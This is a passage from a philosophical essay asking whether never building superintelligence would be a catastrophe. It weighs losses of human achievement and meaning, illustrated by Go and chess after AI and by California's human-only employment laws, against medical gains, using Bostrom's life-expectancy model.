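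John Danaher is more hopeful about achievement. In his virtual utopia, people would pursue it through games and practices they chose, while technology met their material needs. He sees human obsolescence as an opportunity and thinks humanity should organise itself around large utopian projects. On Bradford's account, a chess player who masters a difficult endgame has achieved something even if nobody benefits, so Danaher's proposal would do more for mountaineers than for doctors, whose work is meant to benefit others.

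### The tragedy of never building

Since some meaning would disappear, the case for building rests partly on what people would gain. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that getting rid of the bad things in human and animal life "would possibly be reason enough". *Deep Utopia* sets those gains aside and concentrates on what would be left to live for. Hammerton mainly objects that Bostrom suggests rich experience might compensate for a shortage of meaning without explaining how to weigh the two.

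For more than a decade, Bostrom has opposed giving up superintelligence permanently. In 2015 he told IBTimes UK that the path to the best possible future runs through machine intelligence, and that it would be "a great tragedy if it were never developed". A year later he said it would be a tragedy if superintelligence in particular were never developed, according to Thornhill's *Financial Times* profile *Artificial intelligence* (2016). In 2025 he went further and described a permanent failure to build it as an existential catastrophe in itself. According to index.vn's *AI poses existential risk to humanity as technology advances rapidly*, he has also stressed that everyone will die anyway if nobody builds AI. The same idea is behind his 2026 model of life expectancy. These views are consistent with his warnings about AI, because he wanted researchers to solve the safety problem first.

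Bostrom also tries to explain why his conclusion repels people. Eliminating childhood leukaemia would plainly make the present world better. But if we keep adding improvements, the result eventually stops looking attractive, much as cosmetic surgery can go too far. He suggests that our goals depend on where we are now, so a very different life seems to belong to someone else.

The objector then faces some pressure to say which improvement she would refuse. She can reasonably answer that no single improvement causes the damage, because the worst harm comes when hardly any field still needs people, and it would be hard to tell in advance which fields mattered.

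### Which potential counts

An existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Extinction is the obvious example, but a civilisation could also survive and waste nearly everything it might have had. *Better Futures*, a work from the research group Forethought, compares the scale of the two problems. Let *S* be the probability that we avoid a future of roughly zero value, and *F* the share of the possible value that we then achieve. The problem of falling short is larger than the problem of not surviving by a factor of

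*S*(1 − *F*) / ((1 − *S*)*F*).

If *S* is 99 per cent and *F* is 1 per cent, the factor is about 9,800. The percentages are an example, not a forecast, but they show how Bostrom could describe a peaceful and fairly prosperous world as a catastrophe. The word "permanent" also matters, because a ban that later generations could lift would delay the use of humanity's potential without destroying it.

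Nate Soares also thinks that never building superintelligence would be a disaster, despite the treaty he and Yudkowsky propose. In a 2022 essay he argued that superintelligence is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient. One of his two main reasons was that without it, he expected aliens or their machines to overpower us eventually, at odds of four to one. He called his numbers rough and unstable. He also expected the nearest advanced aliens to be more than 100 million light years away, so this danger is probably too remote to matter to someone deciding how people should live over the next thousand years.

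His other reason applies even if no aliens ever arrive. Greater intelligence can quickly solve problems that would otherwise never be solved, so he guessed that giving up superintelligence would make the future worse by orders of magnitude. He still expected people without superintelligence to eventually settle many stars and use their energy well, if groups could always leave a failing society and start again elsewhere. They would do much of what a superintelligence would have done, "but the long way".

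Soares still thought this would be a huge tragedy compared with what was possible. For the objector, though, it is an achievement because people do it the long way. Soares also thought it entirely plausible that a superintelligence would set up some guardrails and hand many choices back to people. Such a superintelligence would be close to the distant guardian that Yudkowsky's argument supports.

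The disagreement can be put in numbers. Suppose that a share *a* of humanity's potential consists of what people accomplish themselves in ways that matter to others, and that the rest consists of welfare, knowledge and beauty. Suppose that never building would preserve 90 per cent of the accomplishment and 1 per cent of the rest, while building would preserve 10 per cent of the accomplishment and 90 per cent of the rest. Then

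share kept without superintelligence = 0.9*a* + 0.01(1 − *a*)
share kept with superintelligence = 0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*).

These percentages are only illustrative. They imply that never building superintelligence loses most of humanity's potential if *a* is below about 0.55, and that building it loses most of that potential if *a* is above 0.5. Someone who puts *a* at 0.2 therefore has to call never building an existential catastrophe, while someone who puts it at 0.6 has to say the same about building, even though everybody in that world would be healthy and happy. If *a* is between 0.5 and about 0.55, both choices are catastrophes.

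Bostrom recognises that the concept of catastrophe includes a judgement about value, and says this judgement becomes especially prominent with AI. He thinks it would be a bit of a letdown if people in their present form spent millions of years doing "the same old human things". Conti, who wants there to be poets as well as poetry, would probably not be disappointed. Calling it a catastrophe to forgo superintelligence therefore assumes that most of humanity's potential lies in what superintelligence could add, which Conti disputes.

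### Longer lives and larger projects

Supporters of building superintelligence can also appeal to achievement. Bostrom told Thornhill that AI could compress the inventions of the next 40,000 years into the immediate future, and that this might make it possible to stop ageing. If it did, people could undertake much larger projects. People seldom start projects that would outlast them, and those who do cannot see the result. The masons who began Cologne Cathedral in 1248 had no hope of seeing it finished, and it was not completed until 1880. Someone with a thousand healthy years could spend centuries on a single building, or plant a forest and tend it until it was old. On Bradford's account, such projects could be very great achievements because they can involve far more difficulty than an ordinary career.

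A superintelligence that lengthened people's lives would also produce the results they might have spent the extra years working toward. If 40,000 years of invention arrived almost at once, an inventor who lived for a thousand years would have little left to invent that anyone wanted. A machine could build a cathedral in a few weeks. Longer lives don't restore the value of being useful if no project needs people.

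Whether people would achieve more over a lifetime depends on both effects. If *L₀* and *L₁* are the lengths of an active life before and after superintelligence, and *r₀* and *r₁* are the amounts that a person achieves in a year, then a lifetime contains more achievement after superintelligence if

*L₁* / *L₀* > *r₀* / *r₁*.

Someone who lived ten times as long and achieved a fifth as much each year would achieve twice as much in total. But if they achieved nothing each year, no length of life would make up for it. Yearly achievement might fall close to zero in medical discovery, but hardly at all in raising a family, learning an instrument or keeping up a tradition, where a longer life would add a great deal. The argument from longer projects therefore works best for the achievements that superintelligence threatens least. It also assumes that achievement can be added up over a life, but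 a person might reasonably prefer one important discovery to ten lifetimes of accomplished piano-playing.

The comparison also shouldn't assume that lifespans would stay the same without superintelligence. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow AI can all advance without it. People who relied on these would probably gain fewer years, and later, but they would still live longer than we do, and the researchers who developed the treatments would have done something that patients needed.

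## Whether limits short of a ban would last, and whether achievement under them counts

A society might build superintelligence but reserve some work for humans, hoping to gain cures and still have human researchers working toward them. Limits by domain, by kind or by distance are all meant to do this. They weaken the case for a permanent ban only if they last and what people achieve under them is worth nearly as much as what people achieve now.

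### Pressure on limits

Limits are hard to keep when breaking them gives a firm or state an advantage over its rivals. Suppose all countries agreed to leave physics to human physicists. A government that secretly let a superintelligence do physics might have better batteries and radar within a year, and its rivals would have to abandon the limit too or fall behind. Drug companies would face the same choice. But no country gains an advantage by automating its sermons, chess tournaments or love poems, so limits there could last a very long time with little policing.

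A system able to transform medicine would also be hard to confine to medicine. To work out why a drug shrinks one tumour and not another, it would need to know chemistry, statistics and physics, and to weigh thousands of conflicting papers. A system that could do this could probably also write a good history of the Reformation. AlphaGo can only play Go, but a medical superintelligence would keep to medicine only because its developers had told it to, and other developers could leave that instruction out. The Slow Panic adds that our civilisation has struggled to govern far simpler technologies.

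In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about science and society, explains why other developers would want to leave such limits out. He argues that helpful and dangerous truths are closely linked. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons. He adds that understanding the world as deeply as possible is a simple goal, while guardrails depend on what people agree to allow. He expects armed forces, many open-source groups and idealists who value truth to reject restricted systems. Removing the restrictions can also be cheap. The biologist Kevin Esvelt needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain an open model so that it gave far more help with pandemic agents.

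*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen 2024) is about catastrophe, and it quotes a line John von Neumann wrote on the same subject in 1955: "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He meant that harmful techniques can't be separated from useful ones. If we assume superintelligence is safe, that danger is gone, but a similar problem remains within science. A machine that explains to a doctor how a new drug works has also told a biochemist what she hoped to find out herself. A limit that allowed the machine in medicine but not in biology would therefore constantly let biological discoveries through. The arts are easier to protect, because explaining a tumour doesn't involve writing poetry, and an army that wants unrestricted use of the machine in physics doesn't need it to write poems.

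Rules about how a machine may act would also be hard to keep. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer tells further versions of his story about humans who serve ants. In one, the humans may only pass on information. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, but the ants cannot grasp what an infection is and die from a fungus. In another, the humans may act only in ways that ants would recognise, so they lead infected ants away from the colony but never make an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

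Conitzer assumes for the sake of argument that such limits hold, though he wonders whether some people would eventually give in and let the machine act. Many probably would. A mother with a dying child would not insist on understanding the antifungal before her child took it, and few politicians would want to defend the rule to her.

A society that lifted a limit would also find it hard to restore. Nielsen doubts that we could simply turn off Facebook even if it did more harm than good, because it has become part of social life and powerful interests depend on it. Taking a superintelligence away from a hospital that had used it for a year would be harder still.

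### Pressure on a ban

A ban would face the same pressures, and some would be stronger. It gives up the medical benefits that a limit by domain would keep, so the mother of the sick child would oppose the whole ban. It also has to work everywhere, because a secret superintelligence in one country would end it. A limit could survive thousands of small violations, since other rabbis can still write their own sermons if a machine writes one rabbi's.

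The norm against inheritable changes to human genes has survived a violation. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, against a broad consensus among scientists. A Chinese court jailed him for three years, and for years afterwards nobody announced another such birth. The norm survived because he had changed only a few children's genes. It also required little sacrifice from most parents, who can usually avoid the same diseases by screening embryos. A ban on superintelligence would require people to give up far more, and it could not recover from a single successful violation.

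A ban is easier to police than a limit on use in one respect, because training the most capable systems takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use. To police a limit on use, they would have to know what universities, studios and individuals asked the system to do, and a historian who consulted it at home would leave little evidence. The ban's advantage may shrink because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computing power. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the amount of computing power they allowed until the rule affected ordinary businesses.

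A superintelligence that does what we want could help enforce a limit on its role, whereas a ban would rule out building one. We could ask it to refuse to write history essays and to watch for rivals that would write them. Nielsen's worry about unrestricted copies would then be much weaker. But he points out that unless one organisation achieves total dominance, other parties will build their own systems, which will serve conflicting ends. So a limit would probably outlast a ban if a single superintelligence came first and its owners wanted the limit. If several rival powers had one each, they would abandon the limits on science first.

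### Existing human-only rules

Some governments have begun to reserve decisions for people. On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the "No Robo Bosses Act". According to the office of State Senator McNerney, who wrote it, the law would be the first of its kind in the United States. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it primarily, a person must corroborate the result with other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews, and discard it if they cannot. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500.

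Newsom signed related laws in the same period. One bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports. Another bars lawyers from leaving core work, such as drafting briefs, entirely to AI, according to Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*.

The dismissal law takes effect on 1 July 2027, so nobody knows yet whether employers will comply. Limits can shrink before they become law, as this one did. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that Newsom vetoed an earlier version in October 2025, calling it "overly broad". National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* says that bill would have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, and contractors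 as well as employees. The version he signed exempts some defence and aircraft work and lets a union waive the protection in a collective agreement.

The law also leaves employers a good deal of room to claim that a score was only one consideration among several. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that legislators did not define "primarily relies" and predicts litigation about it. This matters because tools for managing workers by algorithm are already common. In an OECD survey cited in ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026), 90 per cent of American managers said they had at least one.

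A New York City law suggests what may happen to limits short of a ban. Since July 2023, employers there who use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission an independent bias audit and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18. They could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it.

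None of these laws is meant to protect achievement. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the California act, defended it by saying that AI systems are prone to errors, bias and misjudgements. A superintelligence that did what we want would presumably make fewer of these than a manager does. Workers may still want a person to answer for the decision, but a manager who checks and signs a machine's conclusion has achieved very little. To protect achievement, a law would have to require people to do the work themselves, and the rule for doctors comes closer to that than the rule for bosses.

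### Why the machine does not help

Suppose a limit did last. A mathematician might work without a superintelligence because none exists, because one exists but is not allowed to help her, or because she chooses not to ask it. On Gwen Bradford's account, her proof is equally difficult and skilful in all three cases. But the cases differ in whether anyone needed her to find it. If no superintelligence exists, people can get the proof only from her or another mathematician, whereas if she chose not to ask one, anyone who wanted the proof could already have had it.

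The case where a machine could help but is not allowed to is harder to judge. A surgeon under a limit, like one under a ban, would meet a real need, but if she had voted for the limit, she would have helped create that need. How much credit she deserves may therefore depend on whether she supported the limit. If a town banned sprinklers so that its firefighters would still have fires to put out, a survivor would be right to feel less grateful to a firefighter who had campaigned for the ban, but one who had opposed it would deserve as much credit as any firefighter does now.

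A ban on building superintelligence differs from a limit mainly in how long it would take to undo. Repealing a limit might save a dying patient by the end of the week, but after repealing a ban somebody would still have to build the superintelligence. A surgeon's work under a ban would therefore be much more like her work today, when the better treatment doesn't exist. This is a reason to prefer a ban, but it applies most strongly in medicine, where a ban also does the most harm.

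Limits that depend on people choosing not to ask a superintelligence for help are the least stable. A historian who wrote unaided would have to refuse help every day while competing for jobs with people who accepted it. She might well prefer a rule that bound everyone, like the rules players already follow in games, because she would no longer have to think about whether to use the machine.

### Games and work that others need

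The philosopher Bernard Suits gave the standard account of games in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He argued that playing a game is a "voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A runner in a 400-metre race wants to reach the finishing line, and the quickest way there is across the grass. The rules forbid that route, and she accepts them because without them there would be no race. On this account a superintelligence is no threat to games, because it is one more efficient means that the rules exclude, like a bicycle.

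In *Games and the Good* (2006), Thomas Hurka argues, like Bradford, that the value of playing games comes from their difficulty, since a game's goal usually has no value in itself. He adds that players accept the rules partly because the rules make the game difficult. They therefore love something good for the feature that makes it good, and Hurka counts this love as a further good. If he is right, work that people do under a limit can be valuable even though they set the limit themselves.

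A surgeon cannot treat her work in this way. If she turned down a better machine because operating unaided is harder, she would be risking the patient's life to make her work a game. Climbers admire Reinhold Messner and Peter Habeler for climbing Everest without bottled oxygen in 1978, though they did not need to and it could have killed them. Nobody would admire a mountain rescue team that left its oxygen behind to make the rescue harder. Some patients with minor complaints might accept a slightly worse doctor because they liked her company, but infants and unconscious patients cannot agree to that.

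A historian trying to date a Bronze Age dynasty is not quite playing a game, even though nobody dies if the dates take another century to find. People who do crosswords refuse to look at the answers because they care only about finding them, but the historian wants to know the dates. If a machine will supply them, her curiosity gives her a reason to ask. This is another reason for a superintelligence to withhold its answers in fields of discovery.

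The Grasshopper, the hero of Suits's book, concludes that if machines met every need, people would have nothing left to do but play games. He predicts that many people couldn't bear this. They would persuade themselves that hand-built houses were better than computer-built ones and that scientific problems solved long ago needed solving again. They would portray the computers as enemies of humanity and finally outlaw them. In time, everyone would forget that carpentry and science had become games.

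This is uncomfortably similar to a permanent ban adopted to preserve meaning. A defender of the ban can reply that nobody in Suits's utopia is ill, while under a real ban patients would still need doctors. That is correct, but those illnesses are also the main reason to oppose the ban.

### Chess and Go

Chess has not declined since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Chess.com, the largest chess site, announced its 100-millionth member in December 2022. Many of those accounts are inactive, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* brought in many newcomers, so little of the growth is due to the machines, but 25 years of losing to computers didn't put people off the game.

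A limit has also lasted in chess. FIDE, the international federation, forbids players to have phones with them during a game without the arbiter's approval. In 2019 the grandmaster Igors Rausis admitted to using one in a toilet at a tournament in Strasbourg, and FIDE stripped him of his title and suspended him for six years. Cheating is a bigger problem online, where organizers can't search a player's room. By contrast, the international federation for correspondence chess, in which players have days to think, permits computer help, and the strongest players now draw nearly all their games.

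The rule against engines survives because players want it and nobody outside the game needs the best move. In drug discovery, researchers don't want a similar rule, and patients need the best drugs.

Go players had a more sudden shock in March 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of his generation, by four games to one. The number of Koreans who can play Go fell about 4 per cent, from about 9.2 million in 2015 to 8.83 million in 2023, according to 동아일보's *'알파고 쇼크 이후 10년'…바둑계서 찾은 "AI는 못하고 인간만 할 수 있는 것은?* (2026), a South Korean newspaper report. The small fall is weaker evidence that Go has held up than it looks, because the count includes people who learned as children but haven't played for thirty years. Public money has also helped. The state has spent about 30 billion won, or roughly 20 million dollars, on Go over nine years, according to 정 (2026),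 in *바둑에 9년간 300억 정부 예산 투입…성과는 '깜깜이'*, whose headline describes the results as opaque.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) found in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* that the quality of professional Go players' moves was nearly flat for 66 years, then rose markedly after AlphaGo. They analysed more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they had KataGo, a free program far stronger than any human, simulate 10,000 continuations, and they compared the player's chances of winning after the move played with the chances after the program's preferred move.

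They also checked whether players had simply memorised the machine's moves. About 40 per cent of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the improvement remained when they excluded those moves. It also appeared after the twentieth move, by which point 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence not found in any earlier game. The study covers only the first 60 moves and relies on a machine's evaluations of them, but it is good evidence that people learned from the program rather than merely copying it.

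The effect on originality is less clear. Hong Soon-man, a professor at Yonsei University, built an index of how many new moves appear in professional Go games. According to the Dong-A Ilbo, the index was a little over 0.3 out of 1 in 2015, rose to almost 0.6 after AlphaGo, and fell again once players began studying seriously with KataGo, which came out around 2019. One Go researcher told the paper that players now often play the first twenty moves from memory.

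Players may not use engines during a game, but they may use them to prepare, and preparation has changed the most. Graphics processors have replaced the Korean Go association's shelves of classic games, and one of its national coaches told 동아일보 that the team now mainly studies games that machines play against each other. 세계일보's *프로기사 연구 모임 시들… 'AI 스승'에 대국 공부* reports that the custom of professionals meeting to study together has faded, and that a long-established study group has declined. The head coach says that differences in strength among professionals now depend on how well they understand AI, so a player could not simply return to the old way of studying.

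Go-playing countries compete in the same way. Chinese players train with their own unreleased program, and the Korean coach thinks his professionals would be much weaker without KataGo. A rule against engines in training would be difficult to arrange, even for a board game, because China, Korea and Japan would have to agree to it and trust one another.

Lee Sedol retired in November 2019. He told Yonhap that he had realised he was not at the top even if he became number one, because "there is an entity that cannot be defeated", as CNN (2019) reported. In August 2026 he gave 연 (2026) a fuller explanation that went beyond rank, in *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생... 결국 답은 나만의 생각과 실력*. He said he had learned Go as an art, which ought to have no correct answers, and that AI had turned study into reading an answer sheet. He had also hoped to advance the game's technique and show others the way, but he could no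 longer do that once he had to follow the machine, and his role lost its meaning.

Lee is only one case, and he had other reasons to stop. He was 36 and had been in dispute with the Korean professionals' association. Since then he has written books, designed board games and taught at a university, though he says he is still looking for his main occupation. The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it* reports that he said in March 2026 that the human game can continue because every human move contains a player's personality and emotions.

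Younger Go players offer a partial test of whether people can care about their work when they grow up with machines that do it better. 경향신문's *류동완 4단이 말하는 'AI 시대 한국 바둑의 미래'* describes a school in Seoul where about thirty pupils aged 11 to 19 are training to become professionals. Many children now encounter Go through AI, but a ten-year-old who won a junior world title told the paper that he hardly uses it except to prepare his openings before a tournament. The sample is tiny, and children who found the game pointless would not be at the school. Still, these pupils keep practising even though they know they will never be stronger than the machines.

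The Go professional Kim Ji-seok told the Dong-A Ilbo that Go has kept its fans because they want to watch two people do their best, more than they want the right answer. So a professional, like a violinist, still gives the public something that a machine can't. But Lee lost the part of his work that resembled science, in which he found better moves and others learned from him. Researchers have little to offer the people who depend on them besides their discoveries.

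In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by four and a half points after starting with two extra stones, a considerable head start. 세계일보's *'인간은 끝났다'던 알파고 쇼크…이세돌 이후 10년, 신진서 290수가 쓴 '인간의 반격'* (2026) still presented the game as a human counterattack. Spectators can enjoy a contest with a handicap, but a patient would ask for the machine if he learned that his surgeon could match it only with a head start.

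Teaching falls somewhere between the two. Ryu Dong-wan, who runs the school in Seoul, has kept his pupils although a program can show them the best move at any time. He worries that easy answers will stop them thinking for themselves, and he works hard to teach them manners and respect. A superintelligence could explain the moves better than he can, and perhaps teach the manners too. His school would then depend on whether children and their parents still wanted a human teacher.

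## What forgoing would cost in disease, death and discovery

Patients could die because a society never built superintelligence, whereas nobody falls ill because a child learned Go from a person instead of a program. Bostrom says 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other tragedies, and counts these deaths as part of what we accept if we forgo superintelligence.

His number is about right. United Nations projections come to 172,975 deaths a day, according to IndexMundi's *World Deaths Clock*. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 61 million people died in 2023, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026). The separate Global Burden of Disease study put the total at 60.1 million, according to The Tribune's *Non communicable diseases drive two thirds of global deaths*. Those totals work out to about 167,000 and 165,000 deaths a day. Ritchie and Mathieu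 (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, expect annual deaths to keep rising for decades as the world's population ages.

It is harder to say how many of these deaths are due to ageing, because doctors usually record a disease as the cause. The closest measure is the share due to noncommunicable diseases, such as heart disease, cancer and dementia. That share is 74 per cent according to the WHO, up from 58 per cent in 2000, and about two-thirds according to the Global Burden of Disease study. Either figure implies more than 100,000 deaths a day. But noncommunicable diseases also kill children with leukaemia and smokers in their fifties, and the category leaves out a frail woman of ninety who dies of pneumonia. Ageing probably accounts for most deaths, but nobody knows the exact share.

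People lose years of good health to illness before they die. Nairametrics' *Global life expectancy rebounds near pre-COVID-19 level at 73.3 years* (2026), which draws on the same WHO estimates, puts global life expectancy in 2023 at 73.3 years and healthy life expectancy at 62.8. Heart disease caused by narrowed arteries killed about 9.5 million people that year. Dementia was the nineteenth most common cause of death in 2000 and is now the fifth.

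### The difference superintelligence would make

A ban on superintelligence would cause at most some of these deaths. The harm from stagnation is the difference between a future with superintelligence and one with whatever medicine people would develop without it, so deaths that would happen in both do not count against the ban.

4.67 million children died before the age of five in 2023. Doctors already know how to prevent most such deaths, with vaccines, clean water and better care at birth, so the main obstacle was a lack of money and organisation. A superintelligence might supply both, but so might governments. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (GBD 2023 Causes of Death Collaborators, 2025) cites a report concluding that targeted spending could cut the chance of dying before 70 by up to half by mid-century. These deaths count against a ban only to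 the extent that governments would fail to prevent them without superintelligence.

Medicine would also keep improving. Global life expectancy has risen by about 20 years since 1950, and the average age at death rose from 46.8 in 1990 to 63.4 in 2023. But much of that gain came from preventing deaths among the young, and it may be hard to repeat. The demographer S. Jay Olshansky and his colleagues found in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024) that improvements had slowed since 1990 in the countries where people live longest. They expect that at most 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men will reach 100 unless medicine can slow ageing.

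Curing individual diseases adds little to average lifespan. Ending all cancer would add only about three years, because most of the people it saved would be old and would soon die of something else. How much we would lose by forgoing superintelligence therefore depends heavily on whether it could slow ageing, and whether we could do so without it.

A ban would often delay a treatment rather than prevent it. Suppose a superintelligence would halve deaths from narrowed arteries twenty years before human researchers did. At the 2023 rate, the ban would let about 95 million people die earlier than they had to. That loss would be enormous, but it would end when the researchers caught up. If they never could, it would continue for as long as the ban did.

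### Estimates of the medical gains

The best-known estimate is in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. He predicts that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He argues that much of the progress in biology comes from a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which happen perhaps once a year. Talented researchers often made them many years after they first became possible. He guesses that a huge number of brilliant AI researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, but not a hundred times, because experiments take time and many depend on the results of earlier ones.

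Amodei thinks this progress could eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's disease and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He repeated the lifespan forecast at Davos in January 2025. It assumes what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". *Full speed ahead!*, by the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, reports that Amodei expected this perhaps as soon as late 2026. Nobody can properly test the estimate until such a system exists.

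His estimate implies that people would eventually make the same discoveries, since it measures AI's progress in years of human progress. If a century of discoveries arrived in ten years, the average discovery would come 45 years sooner. Forgoing that speedup would be a delay for humanity, but the average person alive today has only about 40 years left, so many people would die before they could benefit.

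Sceptics point out that about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval, and that the successful ones typically take around ten years to get through. Bostrom himself doubts that systems just short of general human ability would reduce death rates quickly, because treatments must pass trials and then reach patients worldwide. A superintelligence would face many of the same delays.

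The Covid-19 vaccines show how long testing and approval could delay a drug, even if a machine designed it instantly. Moderna designed its vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Still, eleven months is far less than the ten years a new drug can take, and Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Researchers can confirm a large benefit with fewer patients and in less time.

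This answer is convincing for an infection or a fast-growing tumour, but less so for ageing. A proposed trial of metformin, a diabetes drug that might delay age-related disease, would follow about 3,000 people for six years. A trial of a treatment meant to let people live to 150 might take decades, unless some measurement of the body could reliably predict how long patients would live. So the sceptics have a good reason to expect that fewer people alive today would benefit from superintelligence, but they have given less reason to think that the treatments would never work.

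### What specialised AI already contributes

AI far short of superintelligence already improves medicine. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, a program sorted mammograms by risk so that most needed reading by only one radiologist instead of two. Screening with AI detected 29 per cent more cancers and reduced radiologists' readings by 44 per cent. Results published in January 2026 showed that women in the AI group were also slightly less likely to develop a cancer between screenings, at 1.55 per thousand compared with 1.76. That difference could be due to chance, but the AI group clearly did not do much worse.

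AI also helps find drugs. The company Insilico Medicine used it to choose a biological target and design a molecule for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients that the company reported in June 2025, lung capacity rose by about 98 millilitres over twelve weeks in the group on the highest dose and fell by about 20 in the placebo group. Each group had only about 18 patients, so the result needs to be tested in larger trials. Two months later, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described antibiotics that a generative model had designed atom by atom. Two of the antibiotics worked in mice against drug-resistant bacteria, but drugs that work in mice often fail in people.

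A ban on superintelligence alone would allow all of this, and so would Mustafa Suleyman's proposal for systems that each specialise in one domain. If we forgo superintelligence, we should therefore count as lost only the benefits that specialised AI can't provide. Nobody knows how much specialised AI can achieve. The published results concern particular steps, such as reading scans or designing molecules, and none shows that such systems can slow human ageing.

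An objector who argues that specialised AI would reduce the harm of a ban also weakens the reason for having one. If these systems are good enough to find most of the cures, they will do much of the work that medical researchers now take pride in. The Swedish program has already cut radiologists' reading by almost half. A ban that lets medicine improve almost as fast would therefore protect little achievement in medicine.

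### The price of a loss of meaning

Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence can be used to compare these medical gains with a loss of meaning. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, roughly global life expectancy minus the median age of a little over 30. He supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At a constant risk, average remaining life is one divided by the yearly death rate, so people would live for about another 1,400 years on average. He also considers a much more modest case in which they would have 60 years left instead of 40.

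Bostrom uses the model to ask how much risk of extinction people should accept. With safety granted, that risk is zero, and never building comes out ahead only if

*q₁* / *q₀* < *m₁* / *m₀*,

where *q* is again the quality of a year of life and *m* the yearly death rate, before (0) and after (1) superintelligence.

If *q* covers everything that makes a year good, including achievement and meaning, this condition shows how much quality would have to be lost to justify never building superintelligence. The following calculation about meaning uses Bostrom's assumptions, but it is not his.

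If people would live another 40 years without superintelligence and another 1,400 with it, forgoing it is better only if the quality of a year would fall below 40/1,400, or about 3 per cent of its present level. If they would live only another 60 with it, forgoing it is better if quality would fall below 40/60, or about 67 per cent. In the first case, superintelligence could remove nearly all the value of each year and still leave people better off in total, because they would have 35 times as many years.

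Many people care less about a year in the distant future than about next year. Bostrom represents this with a yearly discount rate, *ρ*, which changes the threshold to

(*m₁* + *ρ*) / (*m₀* + *ρ*).

At a rate of 3 per cent, with 1,400 years of life, this is (0.0007 + 0.03) / (0.025 + 0.03), or about 56 per cent. Discounting helps the objector because people would lose meaning straight away but gain most of the extra years centuries from now. Never building comes out ahead only if the quality of life falls below the percentage of its present level shown in the table. The row for 120 years roughly matches Amodei's forecast that people could live to 150.

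| Years left with superintelligence | No discounting | 1.5% a year | 3% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 67% | 79% | 85% | 89% |
| 120 | 33% | 58% | 70% | 78% |
| 1,400 | 3% | 39% | 56% | 68% |

For comparison, the Global Burden of Disease study counts a year with moderate depression as about 60 per cent of a year in full health, and a year with severe depression as about 34 per cent. So with 1,400 years of life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the objection succeeds only if superintelligence would leave the average person slightly worse off than moderate depression does, and permanently. The comparison is rough because these figures measure health and not meaning, but it suggests that the objection needs a very large loss if superintelligence defeats ageing and only a moderate one if it adds twenty years.

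Suppose that superintelligence destroyed all achievement and meaning and changed nothing else about the quality of life. At the 56 per cent threshold, forgoing it would then be better only if achievement and meaning made up more than 44 per cent of what is good in a year of life. If superintelligence destroyed only half of them, because family, friendship and games survived, they would have to make up more than 88 per cent. At the 67 per cent threshold, the figures are a third and two-thirds. Any gain in comfort and health would raise all four figures.

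### How far the numbers can move

Some of Bostrom's simplifying assumptions make forgoing look worse than it is. He gives everyone the same 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, to produce an average of 40 more years. But 61 million deaths a year in a population of about eight billion is about 0.75 per cent. Most people alive are young and will die decades from now, so discounting reduces the value of their present lives by less than the model implies. If everyone had exactly 40 years left, the 56 per cent threshold would rise to about 72 per cent.

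People may also value extra years less the more of them they have. Bostrom's model allows for this, but only in working out how much risk people should take, and there is no such risk if safety is assumed. An objector can still discount extra years when no risk is involved. The studies Bostrom draws on suggest that the value of a lifespan is roughly proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74. On that assumption, the 3 per cent threshold becomes 7 per cent and the 67 per cent threshold becomes 74 per cent. These changes are too small to save the objection if ageing is defeated.

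Medical progress without superintelligence makes a large difference in the modest case of a 60-year future. If ordinary research and specialised AI would give the average person 50 more years instead of 40, the threshold rises from 67 to 83 per cent, so losing a sixth of the quality of life would be enough to justify never building superintelligence. For a 1,400-year future, the threshold rises only from about 3 to 4 per cent.

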